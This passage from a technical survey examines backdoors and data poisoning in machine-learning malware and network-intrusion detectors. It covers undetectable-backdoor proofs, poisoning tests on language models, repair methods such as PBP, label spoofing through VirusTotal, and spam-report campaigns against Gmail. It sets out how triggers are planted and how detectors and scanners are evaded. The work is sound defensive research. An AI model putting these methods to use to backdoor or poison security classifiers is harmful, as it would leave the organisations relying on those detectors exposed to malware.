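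One backdoor construction applies to any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The malicious trainer adds a check to the model. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's verdict, and otherwise it answers as before. A tester who sends queries will see a difference only by submitting a valid signature, and cryptographers believe that forging one without the key is infeasible. This guarantee holds against a buyer who can only query the detector, for example through a cloud service. A buyer who can inspect the model might find the added check.

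The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the model's parameters and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof applies only to models in which one layer computes random features of the input and training just decides how to combine them, and few security classifiers are built this way.

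Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the result in May 2026 to image classifiers of the kind people actually use. The supplier takes a trained network, makes small changes to a few parameters in its last layers, and adds random noise to hide them. Their proof rests on a problem called sparse PCA. A tester receives samples that are either pure random noise in d dimensions or noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction:

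N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here I describes noise of equal size in every dimension, v is the hidden direction, and θ is the extra variance. The direction v is nonzero in only k of the d dimensions, with k no larger than about √d. If d is 10,000 and k is 100, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ ways to choose those dimensions. Ordinary principal component analysis would find v if θ were large, but here θ is too small. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem, called sparse PCA, when θ is small enough, though nobody has proved it. Choudhary and colleagues show that an efficient test for their backdoor would also solve sparse PCA.

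Choudhary and colleagues count the original network plus noise as a clean model, and their proof compares the backdoored network with that rather than with the original itself. A scanner might well detect the added noise. They answer that a fair scanner should not flag a model for noise that leaves its verdicts unchanged, and they assume that the original classifies inputs by a wide enough margin for the noise not to change them. A buyer could reject that standard and insist on unaltered parameters, for example by requiring training that an auditor can reproduce exactly.

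Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets and three network architectures. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more than 93% of the time. Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger searches distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. But the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, a loss that a malware vendor would notice. They did not test malware detectors, and their construction needs a neural network with fully connected layers, so it does not apply to boosted trees. They conclude that defenders should invest in methods that disable a backdoor without finding it.

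### Whether the proofs cover poisoned data

All of these constructions require an attacker who trains the model, controls the randomness of training or edits the parameters. They apply to a hospital that buys a detector from a dishonest supplier, but not to a vendor that trains its own detector and generates its own random numbers, even if strangers supply its data.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through labels can't achieve the same kind of secrecy. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers and labels some training examples according to it. Ordinary training then produces a model that follows the rule. A defender with the same number of examples, labelled as triggers or not, can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard for any efficient algorithm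 to learn, the attacker's own training would have failed too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a long random key.

The theorem is less useful to the buyer of a malware detector than its title suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a buyer scanning a model before any attack has none. Reconstructing the rule from examples also differs from discovering that a backdoor exists, as Kaneko notes. The result would be more useful to a vendor that had already collected malware carrying the trigger and wanted to block new versions.

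The theorem also doesn't cover the clean-label attacks that threaten malware feeds. In these attacks, the model learns the trigger from the contents of the poisoned files. Kaneko's proof assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor, and it excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised. None of these theorems therefore settles whether someone who can only submit harmless programs could plant a backdoor that no efficient scan would find. Jigsaw Puzzle escaped the scans that Yang and colleagues tried, but no proof shows that it would escape others, and a scan that doesn't assume a general backdoor might still catch it.

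## Repairing a backdoored malware detector with clean data

A buyer who can't tell whether a detector has a backdoor can try to remove one anyway. Most repair methods train the model further on a clean set, a fairly small collection of correctly labelled files that the attacker has not touched. The buyer doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues ordinary training on the clean set, but it usually fails on malware detectors.

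### Why more training leaves the backdoor in place

Training changes a model mainly in response to its mistakes, and a backdoored detector makes about as few mistakes on ordinary files as a clean one, so more training on ordinary files barely changes it. The change to a weight on an input feature is also proportional to the feature's value, which an Android detector records as 0 or 1. If no app in the clean data has a certain trigger feature, the weights on that feature stay the same unless the training rule also shrinks unused weights.

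The clean set can even strengthen the backdoor. The combined strategy builds triggers from values that occur together in real benign files, and a clean set will include some of those files, correctly labelled benign. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that benign files that share features with the trigger can reinforce the backdoor during repair.

Five kinds of fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors from neural networks trained on EMBER, using a clean set equal to 10% of the training data. One retrained the whole network and another only its last layer. Two others set the last layer's weights to random values, then retrained either the whole network or everything except that layer. The fifth, feature shift tuning, pushed the last layer's weights away from their original values during retraining. In all 20 tests, covering each method at four poisoning rates, the attack success rate rose slightly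 and ended above 99%.

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that respond least to clean files, then fine-tunes the rest. The theory is that the backdoor sits in neurons that do nothing else. Xin and colleagues tried it on detectors that read raw bytes, deleting 30% of the pattern matchers in one layer. Against their RAMP attack, it reduced attack success from 95.4% to 88.6% on MalConv and from 21.9% to 14.9% on MalConvGCG.

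*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) offers an explanation from experiments on networks that process streams of events. A clean-label attacker never touches the weights, so the model has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for ordinary inputs. Deleting idle neurons therefore removes nothing important to the backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found a similar overlap in image classifiers when only the last layer could be retrained, and a clean set could not remove the backdoor without lowering accuracy.

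Fine-tuning sometimes removes backdoors from image classifiers. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that it removed a simple backdoor in all 11 runs of a standard benchmark setup, but in only one of eight runs of the paper's own setup, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate. A good result on images is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning will repair a malware detector.

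### Making the model forget first

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) first trains the network on wrong labels until it loses its skill at the task. The network then makes many mistakes, so retraining it with the right labels produces large changes throughout. The clean files don't contain the trigger, so this retraining doesn't teach the backdoor again. On three image datasets, the method suppressed backdoors using 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. On models from the TrojAI competition, 0.1% was enough for recovery.

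The result was much weaker on security data. In the botnet test by Severi and colleagues, a clean set equal to 5% of the training data only cut attack success from about 65% to 30%. That set held about 7,200 records, which would take an analyst about 600 hours to verify at five minutes each.

The number of classes may explain part of the difference. An image with ten possible labels has nine wrong ones, but a network record, which is either benign or malicious, has only one. A two-class model trained on opposite labels can learn to reverse its outputs while keeping most of what it learned before, perhaps including the trigger.

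The team tested only the neural network, because there is no well-defined way to fine-tune a random forest or boosted trees in the same way. A defender can add new trees to a boosted model, but the old ones stay. If the poisoned model puts files with the trigger in their own group, and no clean file falls into that group, new trees trained on clean data have no mistakes there to correct.

### How PBP works

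Post-training backdoor purification (PBP) aims to find the neurons that carry the backdoor and make them unlearn it. Nguyen and colleagues first compared clean and backdoored networks on malware with and without a trigger. In the backdoored network, the trigger shifted the outputs of certain neurons, and the shift grew from layer to layer until the network classified the file as benign.

The defender starts by training a fresh network of the same design on the clean set, with the error

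L = L_ce + α · L_align

L_ce is the ordinary classification error, and L_align measures how far the fresh network's layers behave differently from the suspect network's:

L_align = Σ_l ( ‖μ_l − μ̃_l‖ + ‖σ²_l − σ̃²_l‖ )

For each layer l, μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances of the suspect network's neuron outputs over a batch of files, and μ̃_l and σ̃²_l are the same for the fresh network. The bars denote the length of the difference, and α sets the weight given to matching. An α of 0.005 worked best. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a clean network trained to imitate a backdoored one has to rebuild the backdoor, so the neurons that change most are probably responsible for it.

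The clean set contains no triggers, so evidence of the backdoor has to come from elsewhere. Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which record the average and variance of each neuron's output during training, when the poisoned files were present. The paper describes matching these recorded statistics, but its formula computes both sets of statistics from the current clean batch, which would reflect much less of the poison's effect.

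Next, the defender marks the 5% of positions in each layer where L has the largest gradients, and discards the fresh network. The mask m is −1 at marked positions and +1 elsewhere. The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network's parameters θ, so that fine-tuning has something to correct:

θ ← θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a value between 0.5 and 1. More noise weakens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy.

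Finally, the defender fine-tunes the noisy network on the clean set, alternating between two kinds of update:

θ ← θ − η · g and θ ← θ − η · (m ⊙ g)

The gradient g shows how the classification error changes with each parameter, η is the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. If a parameter is 2.00, its gradient is 0.3 and η is 0.1, the ordinary update lowers it to 1.97. If the parameter is marked, the masked update instead raises it to 2.03, which increases the error. Over many rounds, the unmarked parameters take over ordinary classification and the marked ones lose their influence. Reversing the marked updates every time would damage the detector, because the marked neurons also contribute to ordinary classification.

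The paper proves that this process converges if the learning rate is small enough, but not that it removes the backdoor. Marking only 0.1% of positions left the backdoor working, and marking 15% hurt accuracy, so the reversal matters. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their mask with one that marks 5% of positions at random, a comparison that would show whether the first stage finds the backdoor.

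### What PBP achieved

The main experiments used networks with three hidden layers and a clean set equal to 10% of the training data, about 60,000 EMBER files or 10,000 Android apps. The EMBER backdoor used the combined strategy. The Android backdoor was Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects one malware family. In these experiments that family was Kuguo, the largest in the data.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no repair | Plain fine-tuning | Feature shift tuning | PBP | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, PBP |
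|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android | 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.8% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
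| Android | 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Android | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

PBP was the only method that worked in every row. The abstract's claim of a fall "from 100% to almost 0%" fits the last row well but not the EMBER rows, where about one triggered file in six still evaded detection. The PBP results on EMBER at 0.5% and 2% poisoning are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

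On Android data, feature shift tuning gives better results than PBP at 2% poisoning, with no loss of accuracy, but it is unreliable. With a clean set half the size, it left attack success at 91%, 99.9%, 0.3% and 96% at the four poisoning rates. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell whether such a repair has worked.

Nguyen and colleagues say that PBP loses accuracy because it flags more benign files as malware, but they don't report the false positive rate after repair. Half of the EMBER test files are benign, so if false alarms explain the whole loss of about 2.5 points, the false positive rate rose from just under 1% to almost 6%. A scanner that checks a million benign files a day would then raise nearly 50,000 extra false alarms, while a 0.1% limit allows 1,000 in total.

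The combined score for defences makes this loss of accuracy easy to miss. The score is 50 points plus half of the fall in attack success, minus half of the loss in accuracy. On EMBER at 5% poisoning, the lost accuracy takes only 1.3 points off a score of 89.6.

Smaller clean sets make the cost worse. The table averages PBP's Android results over the four poisoning rates.

| Clean set, as a share of training data | Attack success after PBP | Accuracy after PBP |
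|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 93.5% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 94.8% |
| 5% | 11.8% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 96.8% |

According to the abstract, 1% of the training data is enough for the repair. That amount stops the attack, but accuracy fell to 91.3% at the lowest poisoning rate. About 90% of the apps are benign, so labeling every app benign would give about 90% accuracy. If the extra errors after the repair were all false alarms, nearly half of the detector's alarms would be false, compared with about 8% before.

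Attack success was also lowest with the smallest clean set, whereas a method that located the backdoor should do better with more data. A detector that simply classifies more files as malicious would show this pattern, with both fewer successful attacks and lower accuracy.

Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the repaired Android detectors on the clean set for 20 more ordinary rounds, accuracy rose to between 97.5% and 98.2%, while attack success stayed between 0.03% and 8.3%. Plain fine-tuning therefore did not revive the backdoor after PBP had weakened it. They did not report this step for EMBER, where the false positives matter most.

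### Triggers that also fool a clean detector

Much of the attack's success on EMBER comes from evasion, since the trigger also gets most malware past a clean detector. Nguyen and colleagues put the share of malware that evades a clean detector this way at up to 90% in their discussion but at 70% in an appendix. For the Android trigger, the share was only 0.01%.

Of 1,000 triggered EMBER files, the clean detector misses about 700, using the lower figure of 70%. The detector with 1% poisoning misses 988, and after PBP it misses 154. A repair that exactly restored the clean detector would still miss about 700, so at least 546 of the files that PBP recovered are ones a clean detector would have missed. The five fine-tuning methods failed even by the looser standard of matching the clean detector, since their attack success rate never fell below 99%.

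So PBP did more on EMBER than remove the poison's effect, and this may be why its false positives rose so much. One could check by lowering a clean detector's alarm threshold until it wrongly flagged 6% of benign files, then counting how much triggered malware it caught. If the count came close to PBP's, the repair would be roughly equivalent to lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Nguyen and colleagues report no such test.

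The same evasion may explain why Jigsaw Puzzle was harder to detect than the explanation-guided backdoor but easier to remove. MNTD could recognise detectors with the explanation-guided backdoor but did little better than guessing against Jigsaw Puzzle. In the repair experiments, several fine-tuning methods sometimes removed Jigsaw Puzzle, while none affected the explanation-guided backdoor. Removing Jigsaw Puzzle only requires the model to forget something it learned from the poison.

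In a study of image classifiers, Xu and colleagues also propose applying the same repair to a model trained in the same way on almost entirely clean data, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Seven of the eight repair methods they tested lowered that model's accuracy too, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.7 points, and the eighth ruined it. The loss depended heavily on the amount of clean data used for the repair. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

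Scanners can't reliably identify backdoored malware detectors, so a cautious buyer would repair every detector, even though most may be clean. That buyer needs to know how many extra false positives the repair causes on a clean detector, which nobody has measured for PBP.

### An attacker who knows about PBP

Nguyen and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, the size of the network and the make-up of the clean set, but did not test an adaptive attacker. The two attacks they tested both predate PBP.

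If PBP relies on the statistics recorded in the batch normalisation layers, a dishonest supplier could easily respond by running clean files through the model before delivery and replacing those statistics with the new averages. This would erase most traces of the poison from the statistics. Someone who can only submit files couldn't do this, but could use a trigger with many features in the hope of spreading the backdoor over more than 5% of the neurons. The defender couldn't simply mark more neurons, because marking 15% damaged the detector.

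An attacker could also poison less of the training data than the repair experiments did. The lowest rate in those experiments was 0.5%, while the original Jigsaw Puzzle attack used 0.1%. Other fine-tuning methods worked mostly at the higher rates, and it isn't clear how well PBP would work below 0.5%.

Choosing a smaller malware family might also help the attacker. Kuguo has 2,845 apps, so a 10% clean set would contain roughly 190 of them without the trigger. For a family with 34 apps, like Plankton, the set would contain about two.

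### Where the clean files come from

All of these methods need data that the attacker has not tampered with. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a buyer can collect it from public archives such as AndroZoo, Malware Bazaar and VirusShare, and can ask third parties to check the labels. They assume that the resulting dataset is trustworthy and leave the case where it is poisoned to future work.

Checking labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned files are labeled correctly. If 1% of the files in a public feed were poisoned, a supposedly clean set of 60,000 files drawn from it would contain about 600 poisoned ones, and fine-tuning on that set would teach the detector the trigger again. An expert would have to vet the files, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes a file.

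The buyer could collect the malicious and benign halves of the clean set from different sources. Poison meant to hide malware is among the benign files, so taking the malicious half from public archives is less risky. The benign half could come from software already installed on the buyer's machines, or from files collected before the detector's supplier began training. Either choice leaves out some kinds of harmless software, which could increase false positives.

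The mix of files in the clean set also affects how well the repair works. On Android data, PBP left attack success at 100% when the clean set covered only three malware families, but cut it to 0.6% when the set covered 30. On EMBER, repair with a clean set containing one malicious file for every ten benign ones lowered accuracy to 83% and left attack success at 35%. A hospital or bank would probably have far more benign files than malicious ones, so it would have to collect malware or discard most of its benign files to balance its clean set.

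A buyer with 60,000 vetted files might not need the suspect model at all. Utomo and colleagues trained boosted trees on 120,000 files from a later version of EMBER and reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for PBP. Training on half as many files would probably give somewhat lower accuracy, but the new detector would contain no backdoor from the supplier. Attackers might still be able to use the trigger to evade it. Nguyen and colleagues say that the defender lacks the data to train from scratch, which is convincing for 1,000 clean apps but much less so for 60,000 files. They did not include a newly trained detector in their comparison.

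### Finding the trigger before the repair

Repair is much easier once the defender knows the trigger, because the defender can then tell which neurons to remove. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) look for the trigger by comparing the suspect detector with one they have reason to trust.

The search uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of network traffic with more than 80 features for each connection. It takes one feature at a time and looks for the smallest change that makes at least a set share of attack records, such as 80%, look benign. It tries adding an amount to the feature, replacing its value, and copying values from benign traffic.

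On its own, this search picks out the wrong features because clean models are also sensitive to some features. Neural Cleanse struggled with Android detectors for the same reason. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the packet rate in the reply direction, that feature ranked only 21st by smallest change.

They therefore train a baseline by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another model's answers. The baseline has the same design as the suspect detector but sees only a small trusted subset of the data. Its sensitivity to each feature shows what is normal. For each feature, they compute

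score = (Δ + A + √(Δ² + A²)) / 3

Δ is the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, and A is the difference in their highest attack success rates. Each is divided by the largest such difference for any feature, so it lies between 0 and 1. When connection duration was the poisoned feature, its Δ was the largest and so equaled 1, and its A was 0.1625/0.185, or 0.88. Its score was (1 + 0.88 + 1.33)/3 = 1.07, and the next feature scored 0.67.

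The paper says that the poisoned feature always stood out, but one of its tables shows an exception. The total waiting time between reply packets scored 0.889 when poisoned, while an untouched feature scored 0.914. The two features are related, so the ranking could still lead an analyst to the right part of the traffic.

Once the defender has a likely trigger, the method compares each neuron's output with and without the trigger and ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to attack success. It sets their weights to zero in that order until attack success falls below a limit, then fine-tunes the network on unseen clean data. The table shows the results for password-guessing attacks.

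| Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

These results are much better than fine-pruning's against RAMP, where the defenders chose neurons without knowing the trigger. The exception at 0.005% has no clear explanation. Spelter and colleagues note that this was the lowest rate at which the attack always succeeded, but with only one result per rate, we can't tell whether the cause was the rate or chance. They say that ordinary performance held up but don't give the accuracy or false positive rate after pruning.

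The defender can also use the trigger to find suspicious training records, delete or correct them, and train a new model. This resembles filtering before training, except that the defender knows which pattern to look for. The paper describes this method but does not measure how well it works, and a buyer without the training data could not use it.

All tests used the same dataset and network design, and the attacker did not know about the defence. The obvious way to adapt the attack is to spread the trigger over many features, so that none changes the verdict alone. The team planted two-feature backdoors, which were even more effective than single-feature ones at low poisoning rates, but the paper does not report ranking or repair results for them. A search that changes one feature at a time would also be poorly suited to detecting Jigsaw Puzzle, whose trigger needs many features and works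 for only one malware family.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs data containing the trigger instead of a clean set. For each record that the network classifies as benign, the method calculates how much each feature contributed to the verdict, then groups records with similar contributions. Records with the trigger should form their own group, since the same feature decides all their verdicts.

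In one experiment, a trigger was planted in 1% of about 1.9 million connection records, and the malicious records that carried it were relabelled as benign. The trigger set the time-to-live value, a counter in every packet, to 66, while ordinary traffic had values from 62 to 64. The grouping put 3,233 records with the value 66 in one group and three in the other. The repair then looks at the neural network's connections from the time-to-live feature to the first layer. It deletes the ones the network uses mostly for the suspicious group, with no retraining.

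The repair raised the network's detection of malicious records with the trigger from 5.2% to 90.9%. Detection of malicious records without the trigger fell from 91.3% to 90.9%, and accuracy on benign records stayed at 99.5%. In a second test with two trigger features, detection rose from zero to 90.5%. These detection rates are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of only 231 malicious records.

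The repair did little harm partly because ordinary traffic never had the value 66, so the deleted connections had no other use. A trigger made of common values, like those from the combined strategy, would use connections that legitimate traffic also uses. Høyheim and colleagues also found that the two groups differed less when the trigger used two features, and warn that the method may be weaker against longer triggers. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong but innocent correlation, so an analyst has to decide which groups are suspicious.

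## Detectors that learn from outside labels and user reports

Filters, repairs and retraining all rely on correct labels. Most labels come from antivirus products or users, and an attacker who can influence those labels may not need a backdoor trigger. Researchers have shown how to get harmless Android apps labelled as malware, and security teams have described two real campaigns, one involving VirusTotal and one against Gmail's spam filter.

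### How antivirus verdicts become labels

VirusTotal lists each scanner's verdict but doesn't decide whether a file is malicious. Whoever builds a training set has to turn 60 or more verdicts into one label, usually by counting detections. The builders of the Android and Windows collections described earlier required anything from four to 40 detections to label a file malicious. According to *Maat* (2020), there is no standard procedure, and researchers choose thresholds subjectively. A fixed threshold also goes out of date because VirusTotal changes its scanners. If the threshold is four and exactly four scanners flag an app, the app's label changes when VirusTotal drops one of them. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) explains how to choose thresholds that account for these changes.

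Researchers usually discard "greyware", files that some scanners flag but too few to reach the threshold for a malicious label. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), Android detectors classified an average of 35% of these apps as benign. After a rescan, 27.2% of the greyware counted as benign and 28.1% as malicious. Leaving such apps out makes detection easier, so test results probably overstate how well detectors would do on a live feed.

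Antivirus scanners often use signatures, such as the checksum of a known malicious file or a string of bytes found in one. A match shows that a file contains something known, but it doesn't prove that the program is harmful. A training pipeline that counts detections treats a match as proof of harm.

### Getting a harmless app labelled as malware

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, exploited this gap with an attack they call label spoofing. They took harmless apps from the Google Play store and inserted one file that antivirus products recognise as malware, without changing how the app behaves. They chose ten such files, between 22 and 4,505 bytes long, each of which more than 20 scanners flagged on its own. They put the file in the folder that holds an app's images and layouts, which three widely used feature extractors ignore, so the app's label changes but its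 extracted features stay the same.

Label spoofing lets an attacker who can only upload files get benign files labeled malicious, even though scanners assign the labels. Such attackers had seemed limited to clean-label attacks. The method can't get malicious files labeled benign, so it doesn't help hide malware, but it can damage a detector or get a competitor's program blocked.

The team uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and scanners flagged all of them, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps they had unpacked and repacked without inserting anything, and no scanner flagged any of those. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the team's request. In a separate test on emulated phones, each altered app was flagged by at least one of nine antivirus products, but a single detection would fall short of most labelling thresholds.

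Thirteen detections would meet EMBER2024's threshold of five, if the scanners counted as unrelated, but not the original EMBER's threshold of 40. A high threshold would therefore stop this version of the attack, but a better-chosen file might get past it, since one of the inserted files had 46 detections on its own. A high threshold also discards real malware that only some scanners recognise.

### What the spoofed labels did to detectors

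To avoid polluting public data, Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack by changing labels in their own collection of about 41,000 apps, roughly half of them malicious. They trained five detectors on 80% of the apps. Three used Drebin features, which record which permissions, system calls and network addresses an app contains. The other two used MaMaDroid, which measures how often one type of system call follows another, and MalScan, which measures how central certain functions are in an app's code. The table shows the share of malware caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten runs.

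| Detector | No poison | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 85% | 84% | 78% | 77% | 72% |
| Support vector machine, Drebin | 60% | 57% | 48% | 40% | 23% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 55% | 43% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 60% | 56% | 53% | 50% | 41% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 68% | 66% | 67% | 63% | 56% |

The abstract's claim of serious damage from 1% poisoning holds only for the neural network, whose results also varied a lot between runs. The boosted trees lost 1.3 percentage points, less than the normal variation between runs. Similarly, Wulnye and colleagues found in their work on connected devices that tree-based models were the most stable when labels were wrong.

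Small losses in accuracy still matter to a busy scanner. With the threshold set so that the boosted trees caught 95% of malware, poisoning 1% of the training data raised their false positive rate from 0.6% to 0.7%. A scanner that checks a million benign files a day would raise 1,000 more false alarms daily. But a vendor with 100 million training files would have to take in a million spoofed ones to reach 1%, and somebody would probably notice.

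Attacking one program takes far fewer files. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok with variants of its feature list, each with one small change and all labelled malicious. The next table shows how often the poisoned detector then flagged the real TikTok at two false positive rates.

| Detector | 5 variants, 1% false positives | 5 variants, 0.1% false positives | 100 variants, 0.1% false positives |
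|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Support vector machine, Drebin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, were nearly always enough at the looser limit. At the 0.1% limit that many scanners need, the boosted trees withstood five variants but not 100, and the support vector machine withstood 1,000. The two random forests were vulnerable even at this limit, although forests had looked fairly robust against general damage.

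The experiment covered only one app, and the team changed features without building real copies of it. A modified copy also loses the developer's digital signature, and Lan and colleagues point out that antivirus companies could exempt apps that carry a signature on a list of genuine ones. This would protect TikTok better than a small developer's app that isn't on any company's list.

### A filter that asks the neighbours

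The team tested only one countermeasure, Deep k-NN, which compares each training example's label with the labels of the k most similar examples and removes examples that appear mislabelled. They tried k values of 3 and 11.

With 10% of the training data poisoned and k = 11, the filter raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 points at the strict false positive limit and lowered the boosted trees' rate by about 20 points. Against 100 variants of TikTok, it stopped the attack on the boosted trees at the strict limit, but their detection of malware fell from 87% to 69%. At the looser limit, it had no effect on the attack. The filter hurt the MalScan forest most, cutting its detection rate from 67% to 14% even with no poison in the data.

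Lan and colleagues think the filter failed because the variants are one another's nearest neighbours and all have the same wrong label. Koh and colleagues used the same weakness to beat a nearest-neighbour filter on spam data. An attack with only five variants should be easier to catch when k is 11, since at least seven of each variant's neighbours would be other apps. Lan and colleagues tested the filter only against 100 variants.

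They also suggest adding the resource folder to the features, or looking for apps with nearly identical features and conflicting labels, which a clustering filter could do. They tested neither idea. A vendor could also check the reason for each detection. The scanners assigned each altered app to the same malware family as the inserted file, and one of those families was "webshell", a type of program for controlling hacked web servers. An Android app flagged only as a webshell is worth rechecking, though an attacker could avoid this check by inserting Android malware instead.

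### The mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

*ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its "VirusTotal Poisoning" entry describes a case in which McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. McAfee's researchers found that someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples all had equivalent strings and the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants.

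Some variants could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family. An older version of the catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, says that Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported the incident and that several vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most would not run.

Nobody has publicly identified the uploader or established a motive. The older version states that the variants poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognise the family, but neither version names an affected model or quantifies any harm. MITRE lists no references for the entry and records no response by VirusTotal or the vendors. The uploads are also consistent with someone testing which variants the scanners would miss.

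The incident shows that a stranger can get many broken files labelled as malware, which is a necessary step in poisoning, but not that a detector got worse. If a vendor trained on the files, its model would have given far too much weight to the quirks of one sample, such as its compile time. Removing near-duplicates before training would have prevented most of that, since the files could be recognized by their strings and compile time.

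### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

The evidence of intent is stronger for Gmail. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar mail through. Google recorded at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

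Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved, or whether the filter got worse. He recommends three precautions but doesn't say whether Gmail introduced any of them in response. The first is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The second is to compare each new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic. The third is to require each new classifier to correctly judge a "golden" set of typical attacks and normal messages before launch.

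Limiting how many reports count from each account reduces an attacker's influence. Suppose 10,000 honest users each report two messages, and an attacker with 100 accounts reports 1,000 from each. The attacker supplies 100,000 of the 120,000 reports, or 83%. If the filter counts at most five reports per account, the attacker's share falls to 500 of 20,500, or about 2.4%. Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If a user's nth report has a weight of 1/n, the attacker's share is just under 5%.

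Both rules work only if accounts are hard to get. With 10,000 fake accounts, the same attacker would supply 71% of the reports even under the limit of five. Bursztein notes that rate limits across the industry have created an active black market in accounts. Per-contributor limits also do little against an attack like the one on TikTok, which can succeed with five files.

Users can also make false complaints about legitimate content. In 2017, users of the 4chan forum left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein advises classifier owners to check whether user reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty.

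### Drift detectors and the files they pick

Detector owners who retrain regularly can't have analysts examine every new file, so some use a drift detector, which selects the new files least like the training data. Analysts label those files, and the owner adds them to the training set. An attacker can make a harmless program unusual so that the drift detector is more likely to select it.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on a malware classifier combined with one of two drift detectors. CADE, one of the detectors, uses a neural network to compress each file's features into a few numbers, with files of the same class close together. A file's drift score is its distance from the nearest class centre.

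The other tool, Transcendent, measured how far a file lay from the boundary between the classes in that compressed space. Its score for a file with predicted class i is

score = pᵢ · (1 − pⱼ)

where j is the other class, and pᵢ is the share of training files in class i that fit the class no better than the new file does. A low score means drift. If p is 0.6 for benign and 0.1 for malicious, a file predicted benign scores 0.54. If the values are 0.05 and 0.02, it scores 0.049 and goes to an analyst.

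Each month, the analysts examined the 500 files that had drifted most, out of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and could add only harmless, correctly labelled programs that carried a trigger. The attack succeeded on a piece of malware if the classifier labelled it benign and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

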